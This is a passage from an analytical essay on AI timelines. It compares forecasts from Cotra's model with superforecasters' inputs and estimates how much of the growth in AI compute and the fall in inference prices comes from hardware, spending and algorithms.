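| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
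| Tournament, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Tournament, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Tournament, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Hardware accounts for only part of the 40-year shift. The superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, rather than Cotra's 2.5, and spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, also rather than 2.5. Together, these rates imply that compute doubles 0.80 times a year in Cotra's forecast and 0.36 times in the superforecasters'. Using only the superforecasters' hardware rate lowers Cotra's figure to 0.64, while using only their spending rate lowers it to 0.52. Hadshar likewise finds that spending growth makes the largest difference. The hardware rate matters more in later decades because spending in Cotra's forecast eventually reaches 1% of GDP and then grows only with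 the economy.

The spending forecast also makes the 2090 date unreliable today. It started from $35 million for the largest training run in 2024 and doubled every 8.4 years, reaching only about $300 million in 2050. If the 100,000-H100 cluster in Nesov's table lasts three years, a 3.5-month training run uses up about $440 million of its value. Developers had therefore probably passed the tournament's 2050 figure by about 2025.

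The superforecasters were more sceptical than the 2090 date suggests. Their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, whereas Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. Most of their scepticism must have come from something other than hardware prices or spending, such as doubts that enough compute would produce transformative AI at all.

### How sensitive are newer timelines?

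*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, which uses Epoch's data on growth since 2020, moves the forecast date for artificial general intelligence from 2043 to 2030. In the update, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. Hardware contributes a factor of about 1.35 at the low end of Crox's range, and algorithms contribute a factor of 3.

In a simplified version of the model, the hardware term has little effect on the result. Suppose, for illustration, that AI needs 100,000 times as much effective compute as today.

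| Change | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7× | 4.9 |
| Chips stop getting cheaper | 7.9× | 5.6 |
| Algorithms stop improving | 3.6× | 9.0 |
| Spending and run length stop growing | 4.1× | 8.2 |
| Spending, run length and chip prices all stop improving | 3.0× | 10.5 |

Even a complete stop in hardware progress would add less than a year of delay if everything else continued. This estimate leaves out AI speeding up research, which is part of Davidson's model and would shorten most of the delays. A large error about Moore's law would therefore make little difference to a forecast of transformative AI around 2030, but it would substantially change a forecast of around 2060.

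Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a timelines model from 2023, assumes that owners keep their chips longer when progress is slow, which softens the effect of a hardware slowdown. The model sets a chip's life at 1.2 ÷ (r + 0.1) years, where r is the yearly growth in speed. A chip lasts three years at 30% growth and 12 years with no growth. If yearly growth fell from 50% to 18%, a chip's life would rise from two years to about four, which roughly doubles the total computation each dollar buys. This gain happens only once, and it helps less when a developer needs all of the computation within a few months.

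### More chips or better chips?

Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull between products. NVIDIA had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its fiscal quarter in July.

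These figures describe new chips. The total stock grew faster because it was small when the 2023 surge began. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow towards the same rate. It may already have done so, since Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year.

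We can return to Epoch AI's data on spending by chip to separate quantity from quality. In the table, every chip is counted at its 8-bit speed, and an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

| | Q1 2024 | Q4 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, billions of 2025 dollars | 22.4 | 60.1 | 2.7× |
| Computation per dollar | 0.94 | 1.9 | 2.0× |
| Computation sold | 21 | 115 | 5.4× |

The total is equivalent to 2.6-fold growth a year, close to You's figure. On a logarithmic scale, about 40% of that growth came from more computation per dollar and the rest from higher spending. If computation per dollar had instead doubled every 4.1 years, companies would have bought a third less computation at the end of 2025 for the same money. This effect is larger than the hundredfold example suggests because industry-wide spending grew only about 1.8-fold a year and the period included most of the switch to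 Blackwell.

Most of the growth in computing power from Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 also came from making more chips. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped about 800,000 that quarter, 65% more than in the quarter before, and their combined computing power doubled, according to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The average chip was therefore only about 21% more powerful.

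Chip quality has contributed more to the growth in capacity for running AI agents. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year when 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold, and extra chips of the same kind can't explain the gap. Forecasts based on FLOP/s alone may therefore underestimate the supply of AI services, even if they are right about training.

A leading developer's compute can also outgrow the world's for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, though the top laboratories still use a minority of all AI compute. The record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year (Epoch AI). A developer with 10% of the world's compute that grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold would have all of it within five years. Its growth would have to fall to the industry's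 rate before then, however fast chips improve.

### How a late node reaches AI buyers

A delayed process node takes time to affect the supply of AI chips, because NVIDIA has tended to use nodes that are several years old. Even Rubin, its new GPU for 2026, uses the N3 family rather than N2. So although N2 took three years instead of TSMC's usual two, the delay had no direct effect on the AI chips on sale in 2026. Future delays may affect AI chips sooner, since NVIDIA is reportedly the first customer for A16.

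When a node does delay a product, it sets the supply of computation back by less time than the product is delayed. If Blackwell had arrived a year late, and all the money spent on it in the last quarter of 2025 had bought H100s instead, buyers would have received 26% less 8-bit computation. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, that would set supply back by about four months.

The same delay causes a smaller loss when calculated from silicon area instead of spending. Blackwell performs only about 1.2 times as many 8-bit operations per square millimetre as the H100, so using the same silicon for H100s would have reduced total compute by 11%, a setback of less than two months. The estimate based on spending is larger because it includes NVIDIA's lower price per square millimetre, which is unrelated to the process node. When wafers are scarce, as in 2026, the estimate based on silicon better reflects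 how much compute the world would lose.

A late node can also reduce the supply of AI chips that don't use it, in a less obvious way, by tying up factory capacity. Phone makers usually move to a new node first, freeing factory capacity on the old one. If N2 had been much later, Apple would have needed more N3 wafers in 2026, just as NVIDIA was starting to make Rubin on N3.

Foundries can't respond quickly to changes in demand. Epoch AI estimates that significantly upgrading an existing factory takes about two years. The largest data centres can take longer. Meta expects its Hyperion site, which will exceed 1.5 gigawatts, to take four to five years and be finished in 2029 or 2030. Companies therefore have to commit money for 2029's compute before they know how well 2027's chips will sell. Longer lead times would slow the growth of compute even if every new chip node arrived on schedule.

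### Hardware beside algorithms

Most users care about the price of a given level of ability, which has fallen much faster than the price of computation. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the prices providers charged between April 2024 and November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a test. They estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

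| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.2–25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7× | 0.7–32× |

Some of the decline reflects competition between sellers. To exclude this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can run these, so no seller can charge much above cost. Their prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Dividing by the improvement in hardware leaves a decline of about threefold a year from algorithmic progress, a broad category that includes better training data and more efficient model designs.

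The hardware adjustment is slightly too large because it is based on the cost of computation falling 30% a year. Rahman's 30% is the annual rise in performance per dollar, which lowers cost by only 23%. With that correction, algorithms contribute a factor of about 3.5. On GPQA-Diamond, hardware then accounts for about a sixth of the total fall in price, measured on a logarithmic scale. If computation per dollar improved at the tournament's rate instead, the price would still fall 4.8-fold a year.

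The estimate for algorithms is much less certain than the one for hardware. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, not just the best-value ones, the price on GPQA-Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware progress alone should have produced. The rate also varies with ability, from 1.7-fold a year for the weakest models to 31-fold for the strongest. These are prices for running models, so they don't directly measure how much less compute training needs.

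Although old abilities get cheaper, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the newest models are larger and generate more text while reasoning. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the other two tests. Where progress at the frontier depends on using more computation for each answer, slower hardware progress directly raises the cost.

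Algorithms could in principle make up for flat budgets. If they kept improving threefold a year, a hundredfold rise in effective compute would take 3.1 to 3.6 years with no growth in spending, depending on which of the three hardware rates in the first table held. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms. One commenter replying to Nesov guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would fall to half its rate within two or three years. At half the rate on a logarithmic scale, about 1.7-fold a year, the hundredfold rise would take 4.8 to 6.4 years. The slowest hardware rate would then delay it by about a year and a half relative to the fastest, up from six months, and the delay would grow if algorithmic progress slowed further.
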